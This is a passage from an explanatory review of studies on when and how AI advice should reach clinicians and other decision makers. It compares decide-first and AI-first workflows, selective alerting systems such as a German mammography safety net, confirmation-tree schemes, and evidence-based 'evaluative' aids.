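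Radiologists who decided first were also less likely to want a second opinion when they had marked a finding as present and the tool hadn't. They wanted a colleague's opinion in 6% of these cases, compared with 11% for the AI-first group. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. This happened even though deciding first should make a disagreement hard to miss. Perhaps people who have already committed to an answer assume the tool is wrong when its result differs from theirs. The estimates are imprecise, though, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

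The experiment was small and somewhat artificial. Five of the 24 radiologists Fogliato and colleagues initially selected didn't take part or finish, and they may have differed from those who did. The radiologists had only one image per dog and no medical history, and they knew their answers wouldn't affect any animal's treatment. These limitations make the exact figures unreliable, but they don't as easily explain why the decide-first group so rarely revised anything.

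### Seventy doctors and a language model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, tested both orders on a broader task, with an AI that could explain its answers. They recruited 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine; 39 were still in specialist training. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps. Two other doctors marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from.

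The researchers customised GPT-4 with written instructions, and doctors used it between December 2024 and January 2025, so the model is now several generations old. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group pasted in the case and saw the AI's diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. The 43 in the decide-first group answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted in the case with their answers. After seeing the AI's response, they had to keep or revise their answers. In both groups, the system could also produce a table comparing the doctor's diagnoses with the AI's, with criticism of each.

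The AI-first group scored 85% on average and the decide-first group 82%. The AI alone scored 87%, with a median of 89.5%. The 75% score for doctors without AI comes from the decide-first group's first answers, because the trial had no separate group that worked without AI. As in Green and Chen's experiment, those answers may not match what people would write if they weren't expecting to see AI output afterwards. These doctors might even have tried harder because they knew an AI would criticise their work.

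The three-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of deciding first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so it could easily have missed a three-point one. Still, the interval suggests that a large benefit from deciding first is unlikely.

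The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the decide-first group on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026), the parts that would matter most to a patient. The groups scored almost the same on the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Because the final diagnosis and next steps are worth only 4 of the 19 marks, that lead accounts for about 1.9 points of the gap in total scores, or nearly two thirds of it.

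There are reasons to treat this result cautiously. Doctors joined online sessions in groups of up to five, and the researchers randomised whole sessions instead of individuals. Doctors in the same session may have had things in common, such as their hospital. More than half of the AI-first group came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, compared with about a third of the decide-first group. The main analysis allowed for differences between doctors but not between sessions. For separate parts of the score, the researchers used a simpler test on individual cases, although each doctor contributed three or four. Cases from the same doctor resemble one another, so p = 0.026 understates the uncertainty. The result was also one of several secondary comparisons, and the researchers describe the whole trial as exploratory.

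The two groups also differed in more than the order. The AI in the decide-first group received the doctor's answers, and its list, which was meant to be independent, overlapped with them much more often than in the AI-first group. In 10% of decide-first cases, it failed to show the comparison table. Six decide-first doctors departed from the procedure in at least one case, for example by pasting in the case without their answers, and the researchers rightly kept them in the analysis. All of this could have made the second opinion less useful, so the 8.9 points may not be due to order alone.

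Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these doctors changed their minds. In the decide-first group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) after the AI's response and fell in 12 (8%). In eight cases, the doctor went from no marks to full marks. Eleven of the 12 decreases were of one mark. The number of perfect scores on these parts rose from 61 to 88, and the average rose by 14.9 points.

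Several features of the trial could explain this willingness to revise. The AI gave arguments and explicitly compared its reasoning with the doctor's, whereas the radiologists' tool showed percentages and triangles. The doctors had to confirm or change their answers, and none of their cases had 33 answers. The AI also had a larger advantage, scoring 12 points higher than the doctors' first answers, while the X-ray tool was only four points more accurate than the radiologists who decided first. Fourteen of the 43 doctors typed only the required input, and all 14 still changed some of their answers.

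Interface design may matter more than order here. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers (Goh and Gallo et al., 2024) gave doctors ordinary GPT-4 for the same cases. It found no significant improvement, although the AI alone had a median score of 92% and doctors without it had 74%. Everett and colleagues credit their customised workflow with the difference between the trials, since the AI alone was no better in the later one. But the doctors in the later trial were also more familiar with generative AI. About 8% were using it for the first time, compared with about a third in the earlier trial. Neither trial randomised doctors between the ordinary and customised versions, so the effect of the workflow cannot be separated from that of experience.

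### When experts follow a wrong answer

Average scores can hide cases in which a doctor gave up a right answer. Experiments that give doctors deliberately wrong advice can uncover these cases. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), physicians got diagnostic advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human expert. Doctors at all levels of experience often failed to reject wrong advice, whichever source they thought it came from. Those with less expertise in the task were more inclined to agree with the advice. The researchers think a suggested diagnosis may have led doctors to look for features that fitted it.

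In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts, who examine tissue under the microscope, estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells. This figure helps decide whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing, and experts often disagree about it. They first made their estimates alone, then judged the same images two weeks later alongside estimates from an AI that made its own mistakes. In each round, they judged half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

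With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert moved from the right side to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell. In 29 cases, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right one.

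So the AI did more harm than good at the 25% cut-off, even though it reduced the average error. This can happen because a large improvement doesn't count as a correction if the estimate stays on the same side of the cut-off. If the truth is 60%, for example, moving from 90% to 65% removes 25 points of error but doesn't change whether the sample is judged suitable. If the truth is 27%, moving from 28% to 24% adds only two points of error but rules out a usable sample.

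The 7% fits earlier research. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review that found doctors gave up correct answers for wrong computer advice in 6% to 11% of cases, across several medical specialties. They also cite a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera, in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical decision 26% more likely. But the pathologists might have crossed the threshold in a few of the 38 cases without any AI, because experts don't always give the same number when they estimate the same image two weeks apart.

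The average weight of advice was 0.51, so the experts seemed to move about halfway towards the AI's figure. It was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. There were 19 harmful changes in each condition, but their average error was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

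$$\frac{|\text{final}-\text{first}|}{|\text{advice}-\text{final}|+|\text{final}-\text{first}|}$$

This avoids values below 0 or above 1 when people move away from the advice or past it, but it counts a move away from the AI as a move towards it. Suppose an expert estimates 40% in the first round, the AI later shows 60%, and the expert then says 30%. The ordinary weight of advice would be −0.5, while this version gives 10/(30 + 10) = 0.25. Ordinary variation between two readings therefore raises the average.

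The researchers also ran a regression that predicts the second estimate from the first one and the AI's figure. It gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own estimate and 0.44 to the AI's, which seems to confirm the result, but this method has a similar weakness. Suppose an expert's errors on the two occasions are unrelated and the AI is exactly as accurate as the expert. The first estimate and the AI's figure are then equally good clues to the true percentage, so they predict the second estimate equally well. The regression would give each a weight of about 0.5 even if the expert never looked at the AI's figure. Real experts probably repeat some of their errors, which makes the distortion smaller, but some of the 0.44 would still appear without any influence from the AI. A group that estimated twice without AI would have shown how much.

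The same problem affects the countdown result. Experts also made worse estimates under time pressure when they worked alone, and a less accurate first estimate predicts the second less well, which might explain some of the apparent increase in reliance. It is still plausible that hurried people rely more on the AI, and this fits Swaroop and colleagues' results with the alien puzzles.

The pathologists had also made their first estimates two weeks before the second round, when they saw the AI's figure with the image, as in an AI-first workflow. The study therefore didn't test how a decide-first workflow would have changed their behaviour. An expert who had just typed "40%" would have had a fresh opinion to defend, and the average weight of advice might have been lower.

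More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted the experts into four bands, from under five years of experience to more than 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each band. An expert in the top band would therefore move about 0.18 less of the way to the AI's figure than one in the bottom band. People who were more confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less. Since experience and confidence don't depend on whether the AI is right about a particular image, these experts probably ignored some good advice along with the bad.

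### Why a better AI makes clinging to a first answer costlier

Suppose that a doctor is right in a share $h$ of cases and the AI in a share $a$. When the two disagree, the doctor switches to the AI's answer at a rate $r$, which is the same whether the AI is right or wrong. Each switch gains a case if only the AI was right and loses one if only the doctor was. The difference between those two kinds of case is always $a-h$, whether or not their errors are independent, so the doctor's final accuracy is

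$$h+r\,(a-h)$$

The doctor's accuracy is $(1-r)(a-h)$ lower than it would be if they adopted the AI's answer every time. This gap grows as the AI becomes more accurate, even if the doctor becomes no more stubborn. The table shows a doctor who is right 75% of the time and switches to the AI's answer in one out of five disagreements. The middle columns assume that the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's.

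| AI's accuracy | Only the doctor right, per 100 cases | Only the AI right, per 100 cases | Doctor's final accuracy | Points lost by not always following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.0 | 20.0 | 76.0% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 22.5 | 78.0% | 12.0 |
| 95% | 3.8 | 23.8 | 79.0% | 16.0 |
| 99% | 0.8 | 24.8 | 79.8% | 19.2 |

Deciding first can protect at most 15 right answers in every 100 cases with an 80% accurate AI, and fewer than four with a 95% accurate one. With either AI, the doctor needs to give up a wrong answer in at least 20 cases. Deciding first made sense with the weaker AI but leads to more avoidable mistakes with the stronger one, and the doctor may not notice because their own accuracy still goes up slightly.

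Everett and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern, although their study used graded scores instead of right and wrong answers. The AI scored 12 points higher than the doctors' first answers. Doctors who decided first gained about seven of those points, and those who saw the AI first gained about ten. The veterinary radiologists' tool was only slightly more accurate than they were, so they lost much less accuracy by ignoring it.

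Doctors can avoid this loss by switching to the AI's answer selectively, and deciding first would be worthwhile if it made them better at this. With the 95% accurate AI in the table, a doctor who switched whenever only the AI was right would at least match its accuracy, whatever they did in the 3.8 cases per 100 where only they were right. But a doctor who kept their own answer in just one in five of the cases where only the AI was right would lose 4.8 cases per 100, more than the 3.8 they could gain by overruling the AI when it was wrong. None of the doctors in the studies described so far came close to being this selective.

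The argument for simply following a strong AI has two weaknesses. First, accuracy counts all errors equally, whereas a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary scan. A doctor who catches two tumours the AI missed and causes three false alarms may have helped patients overall. Second, the AI's accuracy can differ greatly between hospitals or kinds of patient. Rosbach and colleagues' AI was trained on one set of breast cancer images. On the study's images, which came from three sources, about half of its results were highly accurate and the rest had substantial errors. Everett and colleagues also note that tidy written cases may make a language model look better than it would in practice, because it has trained on many similar texts and because real doctors have to gather the facts themselves.

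Suppose an AI is 95% accurate on 90% of a hospital's patients but only 60% accurate on the rest, perhaps because their scans come from a different machine. Always following the AI gives an accuracy of 91.5%. A doctor who is right 75% of the time on both groups can reach 93% by following the AI only on the first group, but has to know which patients are in it. Recording doctors' answers before they see the AI's can help with this, even if they rarely use those answers to overrule it, because the hospital can see where doctors and the AI often disagree and check who was right.

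## Using the first answer to decide when the AI speaks

Software can compare the user's answer with the AI's as soon as the user enters it. It can then show the AI's answer only when that seems likely to help.

### Four rules

In the earlier example, the user is right on 70 of every 100 yes-or-no cases and the AI on 80, with independent errors. Most tools show the AI's answer every time, so this user would read 100 answers, 62 of which match their own. Even a matching answer can do harm. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images and then saw an AI's suggestion. They corrected 384 errors, at least 379 of them after the AI disagreed with their first answer. They also abandoned 46 correct diagnoses, 33 of them after the AI agreed. Accepting the first answer whenever the two agreed would have saved those 33 diagnoses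 and lost at most five corrections.

A tool that shows its answer only on disagreement would interrupt the user in the example 38 times and be right 24 times. The share of correct interruptions depends on the user. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior residents but only 55% of those with consultants, so consultants would get almost as many wrong objections as right ones. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) adds that people spend effort resolving each contradiction and gain little from it if they usually reject the advice.

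*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) takes that into account. Its algorithm, TeamRules, gives advice only if one of its rules covers the case and it estimates at least a 50% chance that the person will accept the advice. This avoids pointless arguments, but a person who stubbornly rejects good advice would get less of it.

A third rule is to show the AI's answer only when the AI is confident and the user is not. Unsure people are more willing to switch, as Takayanagi and colleagues found with share prices, and they usually have more to gain. The rule does not help a user who is confident but wrong, though an alert when the AI is very confident could. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2022), all but one participant wanted such an alert, mainly to help them reconsider a first answer that differed from the AI's.

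Finally, the software can send the disputed case to a second person instead of asking the first to reconsider. This avoids the problem of people clinging to their own answers, but it takes up a colleague's time.

### Learning when advice helps

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen used past data to train a model that chooses the thresholds for rules like these. They used Green and Chen's task of estimating defendants' risk. In Green and Chen's decide-first group, people's first estimates had been at least as accurate as the algorithm's 66% of the time. When the first estimate was more accurate, seeing the algorithm's estimate led people to a worse final estimate in 32% of cases.

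Noti and Chen's system has two parts. The first is Green and Chen's risk model, which estimates the defendant's risk without access to the user's estimate. The second is a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, which determines whether the user sees the risk model's estimate. Its inputs are the defendant's profile (without race or gender), the risk model's estimate and the user's first estimate.

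To train the forest, Noti and Chen took 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made without help, for defendants whose outcomes were known. They labelled each one "advise" if the risk model's estimate was closer to the outcome than the person's, and "don't advise" otherwise. Suppose someone put a defendant's risk at 60%, the model put it at 30%, and the defendant stayed out of trouble. The label would be "advise". If the person had said 10%, it would be "don't advise". The model was closer for a third of the 6,250 estimates.

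The forest predicts the label for each new case. If it predicts "advise", the user sees the risk model's figure and can revise their first estimate. Otherwise the first estimate becomes final.

Noti and Chen tested this on 1,096 online participants, who each judged 50 defendants. The scores use the same formula as Green and Chen's.

| When people saw the risk model's figure | Average score |
|---|---|
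| Never | 0.719 |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always, after a first estimate | 0.770 |
| When the forest predicted that it would help | 0.781 |
| Whenever it really was closer to the outcome | 0.825 |
| Risk model alone | about 0.80 |

The forest made the right choice in 74% of cases and showed the figure in 37%. People who had its help did significantly better than those who always saw the figure, though the gain of 0.011 is about as small as the gains from deciding first in Green and Chen's experiment. Showing advice at random did worse than always showing it, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases. No real system could reach 0.825, because that would require knowing what the defendant will do.

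People also moved their estimates 81% of the way to the risk model's figure when the forest chose when to show it, compared with 32% when they saw it every time. The forest's users kept more of their own judgment too. People working alone put the risk at zero in 10.5% of cases and were more accurate than usual when they did. People who always saw the model's figure almost never entered zero, because the model never gave that figure, but the forest's users still entered it 11% of the time.

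But the forest may have learned to show the risk model's figure only when it was lower than the user's, which is simpler than learning when people need help. About two thirds of the defendants stayed out of trouble, so the lower of two estimates is usually closer to the outcome. Such a rule would be right about two thirds of the time, and it would push final estimates down. The errors fit this explanation. With 30% as the cut-off for "high risk", the forest's users wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their release terms as high risk, compared with 38% for people who always saw the figure. But they also missed more of the defendants who broke those terms (51% against 42%). As in Green and Chen's experiment, entering 30% for everyone would have scored about as well.

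A judge might welcome or reject that trade, but nobody chose it explicitly. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness. Nine of the systems it covers learn when or how to intervene, and six follow fixed rules or thresholds. People can inspect fixed rules, but the rules may fail when conditions change. Learned policies adapt to the user, but almost none of the work addresses what they should be allowed to do.

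### Does holding back advice make people more receptive?

The larger response to rarer advice suggests that a tool could have more influence if it gave advice less often. In *When not to help* (2025), simulated people made 91% of decisions correctly with well-timed advice, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. However, the researchers had programmed them to lose interest in frequent advice.

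Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested the idea on 455 people, who each made eight personal finance decisions and gave a first answer each time. For some participants, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random. These participants had been told beforehand that it would give advice only when this was likely to be useful. The others got advice every time. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone got advice.

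The roughly 30% of participants who rated their financial skills highest switched after 53% of the recommendations when the AI sometimes held back, and after 38% when it gave advice every time. The other participants switched after 68% and 73% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes held back. Their acceptance of advice hardly changed over the session, but it fell among self-rated experts who got advice every time.

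The comparison slightly favors giving no advice. On the two decisions where one group got no advice, the other group's AI always recommended a different good option, even to people who had already chosen a good one. This could annoy people who were right, although Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between how many disagreements experts had encountered and their later acceptance of advice. The AI's advice was also never wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether the more receptive experts would have accepted bad advice too.

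### A safety net for mammograms

The largest test of selective advice, a study called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany's breast cancer screening programme between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either found something suspicious, a group of radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall her for more tests.

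Radiologists could use a viewer with two AI features. One was AI-first and labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" before anyone had read them. The other, the "safety net", was decide-first. If a radiologist marked an examination as unsuspicious and the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion. The safety net therefore combined two of the rules above by requiring both a disagreement and a confident AI.

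At least one radiologist used the viewer for 260,739 women. The safety net's results for them were:

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had marked it unsuspicious, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for more tests | 541 |
| Breast cancer found | 204 |

Fewer than one examination in 100 produced an alert, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but a second radiologist also read every examination and might have caught some of them.

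Overall, they estimate that AI raised the cancer detection rate from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 women, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with about the same recall rate. This estimate depends heavily on statistical adjustment because examinations were not randomly assigned. Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination, and they could see the "normal" labels before choosing. Some read the examinations labelled normal in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group.

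Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the radiologists involved and the AI's label. Before the correction, the AI group had 8% more cancers detected per woman and 16% more recalls. Afterwards, it had 17.6% more cancers detected and 2.5% fewer recalls. Their checks support the method, but it can't correct for unmeasured reasons for switching software.

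The design also can't separate the effect of the safety net from that of the "normal" labels, since the same viewer provided both. It can't show whether asking radiologists to answer first helped, because no group saw the alerts before reading. The study didn't establish what happened to the women in the 1,156 cases where radiologists rejected the alert. Some rejections may have spared women needless tests, and others may have missed cancers. Only follow-up over two to three years can show which. Follow-up is also needed to tell how many of the extra cancers mattered, since 61 of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread and might never cause harm.

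A language model can also act as a safety net by checking clinicians' written notes in the background, as it does at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes its traffic-light display, in which green requires no action, yellow offers advice and red requires the clinician to review the case before continuing. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. Among 9,347 patients, treatment failed for 2.2% with it and 2.0% without it, and the difference was not significant after adjustment.

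Clinicians often did less than an alert recommended, even when it appeared at the right moment. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. Notes written with the tool still contained better diagnoses and treatment plans.

### Sending disagreements to a second person

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a scheme that doesn't ask anyone to change their mind. A person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides. If people are right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $a$, and all errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

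$$ha+h^2(1-a)+h(1-h)a$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. With 70% accurate people and an 80% accurate AI, the scheme is right in 82.6% of cases, compared with 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. It also takes fewer human answers. Only 38 cases in 100 need a second person, so the average is 1.38 answers per case, compared with 2.42 for a vote in which the third person answers only if the first two disagree.

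The scheme beats the AI alone only if

$$\frac{a}{1-a}<\left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^2$$

because two people have to overrule the AI. People who are right 70% of the time can improve on an AI with up to about 84% accuracy. To improve on a 95% accurate AI, they would have to be right more than 81% of the time.

Berger and colleagues applied the scheme to six existing datasets: two on skin cancer, two on world events, one on deepfake videos and one on criminal rearrest. It was more accurate than a three-person vote in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer human answers. However, the AI alone was more accurate than the scheme in every dataset. Berger and colleagues still see value in the scheme where law or public trust requires a person to approve each decision.

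These results come from recombining answers that people had already given independently. In practice, a second person might know that a colleague and the AI disagree, and might take extra care or guess which of them to trust. Breast screening is a natural place to try this approach, since two radiologists already read each image. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation in which replacing the second radiologist with Google's mammography AI cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, instead kept both radiologists and added an AI that could send cases for further review, which takes more work but finds additional cancers.

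In the example where people are 70% accurate, the scheme gets 17.4 cases in 100 wrong. A better second person could prevent up to 11.4 of these errors. In the other six, the first person and the AI make the same mistake, and no one looks at the case again.

### What silence tells the user

A tool that appears only on disagreement also misses mistakes that the user and the AI share, and it can make the user more certain of them. If nothing appears, the user can infer that the AI agrees. In the running example, the two agree on 62 cases and are right on 56 of them, so a user who was 70% sure should become 90% sure. That increase is justified if the user's errors really are independent of the AI's.

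Suppose the vet treating the dog with fluid around its lung sees a large heart on the X-ray and records heart failure, "60% sure". The heart is actually a normal size, but a bleeding tumour has surrounded it with fluid, which looks like part of the heart on an X-ray. The AI also mistakes the shadow for an enlarged heart and diagnoses heart failure, so no alert appears. The vet takes the lack of an alert as a confirming second opinion, feels sure enough to start treatment, and skips the ultrasound scan that would have shown the tumour. Without the AI, the vet's doubt might have led to the scan.

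Shared mistakes like this may be common. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, an AI generated diagnoses during 120 consultations without showing them to the physicians. It was wrong in 47, and in 19 of those the physician made the same error. A tool that speaks only when it disagrees with the physician would have stayed silent in all 19.

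The AI's silence is weaker evidence that the user is right when the two tend to make the same errors. Suppose the user and the AI are still right 70% and 80% of the time, but are both wrong on 15 cases in 100 instead of 6. They then agree on 80 cases and are right on 65 of those, so a user should be 81% sure of their answer when the AI stays silent. A user who assumes the errors are independent will be 90% sure.

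Experiments that showed people an AI's answer suggest that agreement reassures them. After seeing the AI's output, radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings, mostly upwards, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. The study had no group that read the images twice without AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from looking again. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI and 20.7% to 33.0% when an AI wrongly reported no abnormality.

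Neither study tested the effect of silence itself. In Wolczynski and colleagues' study, the AI was silent at random, so its silence didn't indicate whether it agreed with the person. An absent alert might reassure people less than an explicit "normal", or it might reassure them more because it gives them no reasoning to find fault with.

How much users can infer from an AI's silence depends on how readily it shows its disagreements. If the AI in the running example showed only a quarter of its disagreements, silence should raise the user's confidence from 70% to about 73%, not 90%. Only 1.5% of examinations triggered the German safety net, so a radiologist learned very little from seeing no alert. Users may not know how little silence can mean unless someone tells them.

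When an AI stays silent, people may not know that it has looked at the case. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), some people using SpotMe, an assistant that decides when to step in, couldn't tell whether it had chosen to stay silent or hadn't acted yet. All 16 participants found it helpful to see a record of the moments when it had held back. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026), an assistant without access to official weather alerts sometimes described conditions as calm while an alert was in force (37.7% of cases). The paper recommends that an assistant distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked".

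A clear message removes that ambiguity, but it can't reveal mistakes that the person and the AI share. To find those, a clinic could send a random tenth of the cases where the two agree to a second person who hasn't seen either answer. In the running example, this would add about six readings per 100 cases and let the clinic estimate how often the agreed answer is wrong.

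## How hypothesis-driven aids find out which options the user holds

A *hypothesis-driven aid* gives evidence for and against a possible answer that the user names. It doesn't show the AI's answer, as a selective tool does when it steps in. To work well, the aid has to know the user's *option set*, the candidate answers that the user is considering. A vet who has recorded "heart failure" has named only one of these. The aid can ask for the rest, show evidence for every possible answer, or guess which others the user is probably considering.

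### Evidence instead of answers

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this approach *evaluative AI*. He explains it with two imaginary friends who both have good judgment. Bluster always gives an opinion, even an uncertain one, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you propose, points out what counts for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and never gives an answer. When Miller polled an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. The poll doesn't show that Prudence leads to better decisions, and Miller expects people to like such tools less once they have to use them, because they demand more work.

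Most AI tools follow Bluster's pattern, which Miller calls recommendation-driven. He has two complaints about it. The first is that people can't tell which recommendations to trust. A tool's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it is right about this dog, so users have to fall back on their own knowledge. Experts then tend to ignore the tool, and novices tend to follow it too readily. Explanations haven't solved this because they usually justify only the recommended answer, and many people skip them. The second complaint is that users have too little control. A vet who suspects bleeding and gets the answer "infection" may be able to find out why bleeding is less likely, but can't ask what evidence supports bleeding.

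Miller also argues that giving people evidence suits the way they already reason. In *abductive reasoning*, someone notices something puzzling, thinks of possible explanations, checks them against the evidence and tentatively settles on one. Miller draws on studies by Klein and colleagues in which experienced decision makers used intuition to pick out a few likely options and then examined them one by one. The good decision makers looked for evidence against each option as well as for it. If the software gives a recommendation, the vet has to explain that output as well as the dog's symptoms, and an ordinary AI explanation helps only with the output.

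His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which can be any of seven types. The tool highlights three likely types without ranking them, and the user picks one to examine. If the user picks basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the tool shows that the lesion's location on the back, its colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, its itchiness and a recent change of colour count against it. The user can examine the other types in the same way before making a diagnosis.

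Miller intends hypothesis-driven aids for decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. He thinks recommendations may still work best for decisions people make in large numbers.

### Why deciding first still ends in a recommendation

In a decide-first workflow, the user answers before the AI does. Miller accepts that such steps reduce overreliance a little, but he still sees the tool as Bluster rather than Prudence, because it merely "pauses before stating their opinion". It then gives its own answer and the reasons for it, and offers nothing on any other option.

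Suppose the vet records heart failure, and the tool then suggests infection because the dog has a fever. The vet now has an argument for each diagnosis, but the tool hasn't helped to test heart failure, because the vet's answer only triggered the tool's suggestion. If the vet entered "heart failure" in an evaluative tool, it would show the enlarged heart and night-time cough as evidence for that diagnosis and the fever as evidence against it. The vet could then ask for the same about infection.

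A tool is therefore recommendation-driven if it returns a recommendation, whether the user answers before or after seeing it. A tool can also collect the user's first answer and return evidence about it instead.

In a 2025 workshop paper, *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke agree with much of this. They argue that people who decide first stay anchored to their own prediction when they interpret the AI's output. They also find a gap in evaluative AI, which produces its evidence separately from the user's analysis. The vet can choose which diagnosis to examine, but the tool will display the same evidence about it whatever the vet has noticed. The paper is an argument about design and reports no experiment.

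### Showing evidence for every option

When an aid doesn't know which options the user is considering, the simplest solution is to cover every possible option. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) did this with house prices in *Towards the New XAI*. Their 302 online participants each judged 12 houses, using six features such as age, location and quality of construction. For each house, they divided 100 points among a low, a medium and a high price according to how likely they thought each was.

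The evidence took the form of a number called the *weight of evidence*. For a hypothesis $h$, such as "low price", and a feature $x$, it is

$$\text{woe}(h\mid x)=\log\frac{P(x\mid h)}{P(x\mid \text{not }h)}$$

Suppose 60% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 20% of the others. Being old is three times as common among low-priced houses, so it supports "low price" with a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. A feature equally common in both groups has a weight of zero. One that is rarer among low-priced houses has a negative weight and counts against "low price".

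One group saw the AI's predicted price and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction, a design Gajos and Mamykina had tried earlier. The hypothesis-driven group also saw no prediction, but could select any of the three prices, one at a time, to see the evidence for and against it. Nobody gave an answer before seeing the evidence.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | The same evidence, recommendation hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
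|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance (AI wrong) | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance (AI right) | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Compared with the recommendation, evidence for every price cut overreliance by about 21 percentage points and raised underreliance by about 7. That was a good trade in this experiment, because Le and colleagues had picked the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them. If the gains and losses stayed the same with a better model, the design would help only when the model's error rate $p$ satisfied

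$$20.6\,p>6.6\,(1-p)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p>0.24$$

Even this is optimistic, because with three prices, someone who avoids the AI's wrong answer can still choose the other wrong one. If that happened a third of the time, the break-even error rate would be about a third.

The middle column shows that hiding the recommendation was enough to reduce overreliance. Adding the full set of evidence greatly reduced underreliance, because people could see which price each piece of evidence supported. The overreliance figures also include people who would have made the same mistake without help, and the study had no unaided group from which to estimate how many.

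The *Brier score* is one minus the score that Green and Chen used, so lower is better. Here it measures the probability that people assigned to their answer. The hypothesis-driven group did significantly better than the other two. However, a participant who put 50% on their chosen price every time would have scored 0.25 and beaten the average score of every group. Participants couldn't know that half of the houses were traps, but the result suggests that even the best group was overconfident.

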